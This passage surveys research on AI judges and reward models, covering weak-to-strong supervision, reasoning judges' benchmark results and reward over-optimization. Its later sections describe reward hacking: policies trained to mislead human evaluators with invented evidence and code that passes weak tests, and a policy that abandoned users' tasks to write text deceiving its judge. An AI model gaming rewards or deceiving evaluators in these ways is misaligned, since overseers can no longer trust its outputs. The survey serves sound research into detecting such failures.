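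Results held up better for preferences. Three small language models learned from comparisons about helpfulness, then labeled comparisons about harmlessness. A student trained on one model's labels recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% for a student whose small model had learned from harmlessness comparisons too. The first student had three times as much training data, which probably helped. GPT-4o judged the answers, so these figures reflect one AI judge's preferences. The students were also policies trained directly on the labels, not reward models.

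Jeon and colleagues also had the student learn how much weight to give each of the three small models. It started with the examples on which all three agreed, then adjusted the weights as it learned. This raised the share of the gap recovered from 22% to 59%. In the image tests, the student usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor without having seen any correct labels.

### When agreement misleads

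Several methods treat agreement as a sign that a label is reliable. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks a weak supervisor the same question several times and gives less weight to unreliable answers. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) use labels from several AI labelers to train a reward model that judges reasoning about biology. They sort each reasoning step by whether the labelers agree on it and whether they agree on similar steps. However, their labelers knew the correct final answer, which quick raters seldom do.

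Agreement is a good guide when raters' errors are independent, but it can mislead when they aren't, as the trap example shows. Suppose a developer collects three quick ratings per pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agree. The share of wrong labels falls from 30% to about 15% overall but rises from 70% to 93% among the remaining traps, because the filter removes noise and makes the bias more consistent.

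In most of their experiments, Jeon and colleagues used supervisors that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and they concede that this may not capture the diversity of human annotators. Human raters might disagree more usefully because they know different things. They might also share a bias toward confident prose, which varying the random numbers would not produce.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to predict which questions a strong model can answer, and use the model's own answers to those questions as labels instead of the weak ones. This beat competing methods on three benchmarks. It might help when raters believe a popular myth, provided the classifier can identify questions where the model's answers are more accurate than theirs.

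In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that agreement alone can't reveal an error that all supervisors share. Suppose two groups of raters give an answer 7 and 5 out of 10. The answer may deserve 6, or both groups may be too generous and it may deserve 3. The scores are the same in either case, so analyzing them further can't show which is true. In one example, Li and Cai show that without any correct labels, no method can reliably tell whether the student will beat its supervisor, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

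Their theory also explains why the most accurate raters may not be the best ones to learn from. For the simplest kind of student they study, the student's error is the part of the truth it can't represent plus the part of the raters' error that it can copy. This extends the earlier misfit theorem to a choice among supervisors. In a hypothetical case where the student could represent the truth perfectly:

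| Raters | Average squared error | Part the student can copy | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few mistakes, nearly all favoring length | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| More mistakes, with little in common | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The less accurate raters produce the better judge, so a developer who chose raters by accuracy, or by how closely they agreed with one another, would pick the wrong group.

Deciding how much to trust each group requires some correct labels, but perhaps not many. Li and Cai show that with five groups, the choice depends on at most four unknown quantities, however complicated the student is. This adds to the case for auditing a sample of quick ratings with slow verdicts. The theory covers students that learn linearly, for example by adjusting only a network's last layer, so it may not hold when training adjusts the whole network.

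### Mistakes made by people

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the second position, in which researchers train a strong language model on time-limited human ratings of AI answers and score it against careful verdicts. Burns and colleagues suggested a similar experiment with third-grade children as the supervisors. The fast and slow judgments that Evans and colleagues collected come closest, but they are about whales and political claims rather than AI answers.

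Such an experiment should compare the student with both a single quick rater and a majority vote of quick raters. In the trap example, the fitted reward model recovers 50% of the gap when the baseline is one rater. A majority vote among many raters is right on 80% of pairs, so the model recovers none of the gap when the majority is the baseline. Any gain over the majority would have to come from something other than averaging.

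The researchers could also train a second student on labels with as many mistakes, but scattered at random across the pairs. If both students did equally well, the raters' real mistakes would be no easier to copy than random ones, and the results with small models might also hold for human raters. If the second student did much better, as it did in the science-question test, the success of students supervised by small models would be a poor guide to what a judge can learn from hurried people.

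## What judges gain by reasoning before they score

A scalar reward model reads each answer once and outputs a number, however hard the answer is to judge. A reasoning judge can do more work on harder cases. It reads what it has already written before writing each new word, so it can solve a problem itself and compare its result with the answer before scoring. This work could add information that quick ratings lack. But developers still train the judge's verdicts to match labels, and if those labels are quick ratings, the judge may only learn to write plausible reasons for the choices a hurried person would make.

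### One judgment, step by step

The judge receives instructions, a question and one or more answers. It writes down criteria, checks claims or works through the problem, then gives a score or picks an answer. Its wording is partly random, so a second run produces a different analysis. Developers often run the judge several times and average the scores or take a majority vote.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to check solutions to mathematics problems in this way. After each analysis, the judge answers the question "Is the answer correct?", and its score is the average probability it gives to "Yes" over K analyses, usually 32:

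score = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, analysis k)

In one of their examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it, and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly converts the minutes to hours and adds 4 + 2 + 1.5 to get 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. This mistake could easily have fooled a hurried rater. A conventional verifier, which scores the solution without writing anything, gave it 0.84 out of 1. The reasoning judge redid the last step as 1.5 / 7.5, got 20%, and gave the solution 0.25. The result was less clear in a harder example with an algebra slip, where the judge's average score for the wrong solution was 0.44, only just below the halfway mark between wrong and right.

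Reasoning can also justify a choice based on surface features. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Response A used hashtags, left out the product's name and went over the limit. Response B named the product, stayed within the limit and had the heading "Under 100 Characters". The human expert preferred B, and so did OpenAI's o3-mini. But o3-mini's reasons were that B mentioned the limit in its heading, used emoji and labeled its options clearly. It hadn't counted the characters. If B's advertisements had been 150 characters long under the same heading, those reasons would have supported B just as well. A larger model, o3, did check the length and noticed the missing name, but an accuracy test scores both models as correct because they both chose B.

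### Imitation, then reinforcement

Developers usually train a reasoning judge in two stages. The judge first learns to imitate written judgments. It then writes its own, and training reinforces those whose verdict matches a label.

DeepSeek's generalist reward model follows this plan. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write several judgments of each example and discarded those with the wrong verdict. They also dropped examples that the model always got right. They trained the model on the rest, then had it write new judgments. It received +1 when its scores put the labeled best answer first and −1 when they didn't. Reinforcement learning made the successful judgments more likely, along with all the reasoning in them, sound or not.

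Keeping every analysis that reaches the correct verdict lets through a lot of bad reasoning, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Suppose a model properly checks 400 solutions and guesses about another 600. The filter keeps the 400 good analyses and about 300 lucky guesses, so the model learns nothing about checking from about 43% of its training examples. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the model a correct solution while it wrote the training examples, which made errors easier to find.

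DeepSeek's team sometimes gave the model a different hint by telling it which answer was best. The model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. This kind of hint gives the model a conclusion to justify but doesn't help it find the error, as a correct solution would. Removing the hinted examples from the first stage lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4.

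The second stage doesn't always add much. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to copy the scores and reasoning of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Reinforcement mainly fixed the format of the judges' output. Before it, 5–10% of judgments repeated themselves or never stopped, and afterward fewer than 1% did.

### The main designs

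DeepSeek's judge writes its own principles for each question before it criticizes the answers. Good principles help, but a model can't always find them. When GPT-4o wrote principles for difficult chat questions, its accuracy hardly changed (76.1% without them and 75.9% with them). Using only principles that had previously led to the right verdict raised accuracy to 77.8%. The team needed the labels to select those principles, so the result shows how much better criteria could help but doesn't show that GPT-4o could achieve this alone.

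Meta's J1 skips the imitation stage and doesn't use human preference labels. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built its 22,000 training pairs so that the better answer was known from the start. In 5,000 mathematics pairs, the losing answer had the wrong result. In the other 17,000, the losing answer came from a model that altered a user's request and answered the altered version. One of J1's rewards required it to pick the better answer in both orders, which discourages favoring whichever comes first. These labels can't reflect a rater's taste for long answers, but an answer to the wrong request may be easier to detect than the flaws in ordinary answers.

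*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) also goes straight to reinforcement learning, starting from models that had already learned to reason at length. Its training labels are more mixed.

| Judge | What it writes before the verdict | What the verdict has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A check of each step of one solution | Whether the solution is correct |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Principles, then a critique of each answer | Labels in preference datasets |
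| Whitehouse and colleagues | Criteria, and often its own answer for comparison | Answer keys, or which request the answer was written for |
| Guo and colleagues | A long free-form analysis | Preference datasets, GPT-4o's choices and, for the larger judge, answer keys |
| Wang and colleagues | A list of specific reasons | Experts' choices, with a further reward for matching their reasons |

Several designs are meant to use reasoning more selectively. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a scalar reward model with a reasoning judge. *JudgePanel* (2026) simulates a discussion among several speakers, ideally only when they initially disagree.

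### Where reasoning helps

Guo and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. They trained a second set of judges from the same starting models and on the same data, but to give verdicts without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench for judges with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Category | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
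| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Difficult chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Reasoning before scoring made the judges much better on reasoning problems but had mixed effects elsewhere. The larger judge became four points worse at difficult chat. On a separate test, reasoning raised agreement with human labels for qualities such as clarity and formality by two to three points. The comparison may slightly favor reasoning, because the starting models had already learned to think before answering and the direct judges had to stop doing so.

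J1 shows a similar pattern on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that includes pairs with answer keys as well as votes from a public arena. Training raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model from 65.7% to 72.9% on the pairs with answer keys. The gain was 13 points in mathematics but only about five in graduate-level science. On the public votes, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.3%.

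J1 may still have learned something about ordinary answers. Very different judges get similar scores on those votes, and the highest in J1's comparison, 68.3%, belongs to a scalar reward model. The votes may be too noisy for any judge to predict much better. A judge that recognized voters' mistakes would also score lower for disagreeing with them. The result is therefore weak evidence against reasoning, but the claim that reasoning improves judgments of ordinary conversation still has little support.

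JudgeBench avoids this problem by using difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. Wang and colleagues compared a public scalar reward model with two versions of their own 30-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They rewarded one version only for matching experts' choices and the other for matching both their choices and their reasons.

| JudgeBench category | Scalar reward model | Reasoning judge, choices only | Reasoning judge, choices and reasons |
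|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 59.7% | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| Reasoning | 66.3% | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | 83.9% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Coding | 50.0% | 76.2% | 95.2% |
| Overall | 65.0% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The scalar model was no better than chance at coding but slightly ahead in mathematics. It used a different base model and different training data, so the differences can't all be attributed to reasoning. In DeepSeek's results, a scalar model trained on compatible data beat the reasoning judge on PPE's pairs with answer keys, 66.7% to 59.8%, but the reasoning judge did better on RewardBench and another general test. The reasoning judge's base model, Gemma-2-27B, came out before long reasoning became a standard part of training, which may be why writing an analysis helped it less with checkable problems.

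Scores have since risen. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that GPT-4o and top earlier reward models score about 64% on JudgeBench, and it describes RewardBench as nearly saturated. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, reports 88.3% on JudgeBench for its reasoning judge. With a 4,096-token limit on the judge's output, the score fell to 83.7% because some analyses were cut off before a verdict.

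Such details make it hard to rank judges from different papers. JudgePanel excludes outputs without a readable verdict from its accuracy figures, which would hide a failure of this kind. It uses 620 JudgeBench pairs, while J1 uses 350 and counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the two responses in both orders. A judge that guessed at random, independently each time, would score 50% by the usual method and 25% by J1's. J1's score of 60.0% is therefore better than it looks beside the others.

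### What more computing buys

DeepSeek's judge averaged 67.9% across several benchmarks with one randomly sampled judgment, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. A single judgment that used the most probable word at every step scored 69.9%, so sampling 32 judgments improved on it by about one point. Using a second network to discard the less reliable half of the judgments raised the average to 72.8%. J1 gained 0.8 points on PPE from a vote among 32 analyses.

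These gains are small because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. The larger judge from Guo and colleagues was right on 80.7% of pairs across three sets of questions with answer keys. A majority vote among five of its analyses was right on 81.7%, but it would have been right on about 95% if each analysis had independently had an 80.7% chance of being right.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model trained mostly to solve problems, writes long analyses. On a sample of 300 RewardBench examples, it did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had been trained to judge, though only through DeepSeek's imitation stage.

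Reasoning judges can require a lot of computation. Ranking 32 answers by comparing every pair takes 496 judgments, or 2,480 with five votes on each. A knockout tournament takes only 31, or 155 with five votes on each, but it mainly identifies the winner. Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many machines to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy. *FairJudge* (2026) reports a fast mode that runs 12 to 13 times as quickly and is only marginally less accurate, which suggests that many judgments don't need the full procedure.

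### Which labels the verdict has to match

Reasoning enables a judge to disagree with quick raters, but the training labels determine whether disagreement is rewarded. In the trap pairs from the earlier example, 70% of quick raters choose the worse answer. If the judge earns +1 for matching a rater and −1 otherwise, choosing the better answer earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and choosing the worse one earns +0.4. Training therefore favors a judge that finds the hidden error, calls it minor and prefers the flawed answer for its clarity over a judge that finds the error and follows its own analysis. The log-odds argument about scalar reward models thus applies to reasoning judges too, at least if training continues for long enough and traps are recognizable.

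Answer keys remove this incentive because they mark the better answer as better even when it looks worse. They exist only for certain subjects, so their usefulness depends largely on how well the skill transfers to other subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier on grade-school mathematics and used it to choose among 32 solutions to each harder problem. In abstract algebra, a single attempt was right 37.9% of the time. Choosing with a conventional verifier raised this to 50%, and the reasoning verifier raised it to 53.5%. On elementary problems, the reasoning verifier led by only half a percentage point. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the skill transfers to subjects without answer keys, because abstract algebra is also mathematics and has answer keys.

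A judge can become good at checking without being trained on checked labels. The smaller judge from Guo and colleagues wasn't trained on the 180,000 program-verified pairs. It learned from preference datasets and GPT-4o's choices, yet reasoning raised its accuracy on reasoning problems by 10.5 points. The ability probably came from its starting model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This result supports the view that labels can bring out skills a model already has. It would also make sense if most labels for such problems are right, because checking the work then earns reward. The result doesn't show what the judge would do where raters are usually wrong.

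Expert labels are a better target than quick ratings, but a judge may still learn too little from the experts' choices alone. Wang and colleagues trained a judge on HelpSteer3, in which expert annotators explain their choices. When they rewarded the judge only for its choice, the share of the experts' reasons that it also found fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge had stopped much of its checking because vague praise earned the same reward.

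The second version earned a reward only if its choice was right and its reasons matched the experts'. It found 37% of their reasons, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. During training, the two versions matched the experts' choices about equally often, but the second did 6.3 points better on JudgeBench. So two judges can match preference labels equally often even though one is better at recognizing correct answers.

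Rewarding a judge for giving the experts' reasons brings it closer to a careful expert, but also penalizes it for noticing something the experts missed. The reward is higher when the matching reasons come first. If an expert gave two reasons and the judge lists exactly those, its reward is (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1. If the judge lists a real error that the expert overlooked before those two reasons, its reward drops to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. If that error leads it to choose the answer the expert didn't choose, it gets no reward.

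Labels written by another AI model raise a different problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b both to label the training data and to test the judges. Before training, Qwen3 models usually agreed with it more when they reasoned. After training, the difference between judges that reasoned and judges that scored directly was much smaller, although it reappeared when the judges were used to train policies. This controlled design suits a study of how judges learn, but agreement with gpt-oss-120b can't show that a judge has exceeded people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using one family of judges for both training and final evaluation makes the test circular. It recommends evaluating with an unrelated judge, human labels kept out of training or a verifiable measure.

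### Do the written reasons drive the verdict?

A judge could form an impression first and then write an analysis that supports it. One way to detect this is to alter something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (*Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026) gave five small judges pairs of summaries with the same content in different words. They padded one summary or made its tone more assertive, and measured how far the verdicts shifted toward it. In another test, they labeled each summary with the kind of system that had supposedly written it, then told the judge that the labels had been reversed.

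| Procedure | Shift toward padding (percentage points) | Shift toward assertive tone (percentage points) | Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then explanation | 4–11 | 4–11 | 76–85% |
| Analysis by criteria, then verdict | 9–14 | 8–14 | 76–82% |
| Evidence fixed first, then scores, then verdict | 0–2 | 0–2 | 5–22% |

Simply asking for an analysis before the verdict made the judges more sensitive to style. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency led the judges to give assertive prose extra credit. The last procedure removed most of the effect by requiring the judge to quote evidence first and then score from those notes alone.

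With that procedure, the judges also declared a tie on 82–94% of pairs with equal content, which was the right answer. But a judge that called everything a tie would look just as resistant to style, so the procedure also needs testing on pairs in which one summary is clearly better. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals. Its judges are prompted models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and judges trained to reason may behave differently.

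Another test is to remove the reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent on easy pairs when they had to answer immediately. On hard pairs, a weaker model became much less consistent, while some of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. The analysis evidently affects many verdicts. But greater consistency doesn't prove greater accuracy, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. The ten-point gain on reasoning problems in the experiment by Guo and colleagues is better evidence that analysis can improve a verdict.

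Wang and colleagues found that when they rewarded a judge only for giving the experts' reasons, it began to reach verdicts that contradicted its own analysis.

A more direct test would be to edit the judge's analysis. In the song problem, a researcher could change the judge's 20% to 12% and let it continue. If it then accepted the wrong solution, its verdict depended on the calculation. For the advertisements, the researcher could replace the remark about the heading with a count that put B over the limit. If the judge still chose B, it would be relying on something it hadn't written down.

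## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

The accuracy figures for reasoning judges come from fixed sets of answers. To exceed quick human ratings in the most demanding sense, a judge must also stay accurate while a policy trains against it. If it doesn't, the result is over-optimization, where the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

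### True quality rises, peaks and falls

Measuring over-optimization closely takes many human ratings, because researchers need new ones at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as an answer's true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against the small models and tracked the scores from both the small and large models.

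The small models' scores kept going up. True quality rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality, and d is the policy's distance from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (the average of the log ratio in the penalized reward from the first section). α controls the early gains, and β controls how soon they turn into losses. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when the distance is 4.5 and falls back to zero at 12.2. After that, the policy is worse than when it started.

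A similar curve, d(α − βd), fitted a simpler method in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels led to higher true quality and less over-optimization. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the 2022 work gave no explicit formula for the effect of the number of labels.

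Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may go on rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error alone would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but it wouldn't make quality fall. If the score is true quality plus independent random error, and the two vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average.

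The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes, since the large model's score was the truth by definition. So a reward model that has learned the labels imperfectly is enough to cause over-optimization, even without hurried or biased raters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want. A developer who relies on quick ratings has to worry about that difference as well as the reward model's errors in learning the labels.

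Later work found much the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a recent 35-billion-parameter model on counseling and story writing. In both tasks, the reward model's score rose throughout training, but the score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

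The counseling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' annotations, so expert labels didn't prevent over-optimization either. The benchmarks only estimate quality, but putting a galaxy in nearly every story is unlikely to have improved them all.

### When people approve more wrong answers

"Okay" and "galactic" are easy to spot. It would be worse if training against a judge produced errors that people also missed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had answer keys that the evaluators couldn't see.

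The team hired 35 people through Upwork, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Everyone judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. The team ran three versions of the experiment, with different training rewards.

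| Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: reward model trained on untimed evaluations | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: reward model trained on public arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three versions, but correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming.

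Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Correct judgments also earned them more money.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, people tended to write a few simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made people rely more on their tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to see.

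This is weaker support for the first position than it looks, because the largest rise, 24.1 points, came from the reward model trained on evaluations without a time limit. The result for that model isn't evidence of what quick ratings do. The arena votes are a better example of quick ratings, and the programming reward was designed to imitate what hurried evaluators check.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

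*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies two serious problems with the reading task, both found in the code. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but never the story. The policy received the story, but the code cut it from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened versions no longer contained enough to settle the question.

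So the policy mostly couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it anyway. The policy could only learn to sound plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with arena votes, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repaired this version by giving the policy and the reward model the full story, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to little better than chance. Even then, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

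The original paper's first author defended leaving out the story, arguing that human judges in earlier research hadn't read the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help checking arguments. An appendix table in the original paper does omit the story from the reward models' inputs, but the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so few readers would have drawn the right conclusion.

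A fault in the training code doesn't change the finding that people who had the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. This shows that a policy rewarded by a judge that can't check facts may learn to persuade people who can. That could matter in practice, since real raters often lack the sources to check facts. But the reading results no longer show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the 24 points are a poor guide to its size.

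The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the rest were intact. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the full set of tests, its programs were correct more often and evaluators' confidence in them was better calibrated. This suggests that weak checks caused at least part of the trouble, though the weak check here was two unit tests, not a learned judge.

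The re-examination repaired one of the three versions and didn't rerun the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes became more convincing. If they did, by as much as in the original study, people would catch a smaller share of the errors but still accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong and evaluators would accept 46.7% of those, or 24% of all answers. Afterward, 28% would be wrong and evaluators would accept 70.2% of those, or 20% of all answers.

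### Reasoning judges and outputs that deceive them

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring holds up better. They used the small judges they had trained to predict gpt-oss-120b's scores from 0 to 9, some of which reasoned before scoring. As in the 2022 experiment, they trained policies against the small judges and had the large model, their standard judge, score the results.

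Every policy trained against a judge that scored directly ended up severely over-optimized. Most earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge while the standard judge gave them lower scores. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it, nor did giving the judge criteria the standard judge had written for each request.

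When models were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from the standard judge kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. On a graph, this looks like the result defenders of AI judges hope for.

When the researchers read the outputs, they saw that the best-scoring policy had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it wrote text aimed at the judge, in which it misrepresented the task and claimed the answer was good. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the standard judge's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but the judge still gave high scores.

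The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares models' answers, this policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time. It was trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from other models did less well on the benchmark, so training doesn't always produce this strategy.

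The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the standard judge closely, and they seem to have inherited its weakness. Training could no longer gain much from differences between the two, so it produced outputs that fooled both. The 2022 experiment left out this kind of failure, though Gao and colleagues had warned that their curve might break down once policies could manipulate the judge.

Humans didn't rate these outputs, but almost anyone would presumably notice that the task hadn't been done. If so, a quick human rating would have been better than the reasoning judge here. This failure is surprising in a judge that does so well on tests, and the judge didn't learn it from human raters.

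### Why similar test scores hid the difference

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the standard judge on 738 examples. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement | Result of training a policy against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Over-optimization |
| 14B, scores directly with written criteria | 89.7 | Over-optimization |
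| 4B, reasons, trained only by reinforcement | 85.1 | Over-optimization |
| 4B, reasons, first imitated the standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores from the standard judge, through deceptive outputs |
| 8B, reasons, first imitated the standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores from the standard judge, through deceptive outputs |

The two 4B judges differ by less than a point, yet training against them led to opposite results, as scored by the standard judge. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to over-optimization.

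One reason is that a test contains few of the outputs that training will reach. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain type of deceptive answer once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 738 of the policy's answers has about a 7% chance of including even one deceptive answer of this type. But if the policy writes a million answers in training, it would produce about 100 of this type even if its behavior never changed. Because the judge rewards each one, training also makes them more common.

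Test scores also count all mistakes equally. Two judges that each rate 90% of answers correctly get the same score, even if one's mistakes follow no pattern and the other overrates a single recognizable type of bad answer. A policy can learn to exploit only the second judge, by producing that type of answer.

Finally, the labels in this test came from the standard judge, so any weakness that a small judge shared with it counted as agreement.

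A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be exploited more often in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two AI judges that check mathematics answers, one of them a retrained version of the other. The retrained judge had 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers, against 93.3% for the original. But on hard problems, models trained against the retrained judge exploited it in all three runs, while those trained against the original did so in only one of three. The retrained judge was much more likely to accept certain short outputs that contained no answer.

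### Predicting which flaws training will find

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a developer would like to know which ones matter before paying for a training run. Lyu and colleagues propose a simple measure they call exposure:

exposure = outputs per step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 outputs per step. If 2% contain flaw A and the judge accepts 61% of those, it rewards about 3.1 outputs with flaw A per step. If 0.5% contain flaw B and the judge accepts 90% of those, it rewards only about 1.2 outputs with flaw B. The policy should learn flaw A first because it is more common, even though the judge is better at catching it.

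Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs. The judge's ordinary accuracy was a misleading predictor of exploitation. For ten further runs, the team recorded before training which flaw they expected policies to exploit, and they were right in nine.

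The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares each output with others for the same problem, so a reward counts for more when few of the others earn one. On hard problems, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded output in its group, and it had about 2.6 times as much influence on the model as it did on easy problems. Hard problems are also where developers most want a judge to stand in for people.

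The experiment used one small policy and mathematics problems. The researchers had to plant the flaws, because the original policy showed them in only 19 of 174,760 answers and no exploitation occurred in runs without planting. The measure can't cover flaws nobody has thought to look for. It also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

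*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave AI judges known biases and recorded when policies began to exploit them. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to start earlier when the feature a judge favored usually accompanied real success at the task. Surface qualities such as length, structure and a confident tone often accompany good answers, so a bias toward them may be among the first that policies exploit.

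The timing also depends on the training setup. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can follow very different paths when the learning rate, prompt order or number of attempts changes. An audit of the judge and the starting policy may therefore show what is likely to go wrong first without showing when it will happen.

### What might keep a judge accurate

The oldest remedy is to keep the policy near its starting point. In the 2022 experiment, penalizing distance from that point had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve true quality at a given distance, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. Stopping early is useful, but a developer needs some other measure of quality to know when to stop.

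Blocking a known flaw may not delay exploitation for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one flaw blocked by a fixed rule. Blocking the flaw that the judge accepted most often didn't stop the policy, which had been exploiting a different flaw and did so again. When they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, it moved to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

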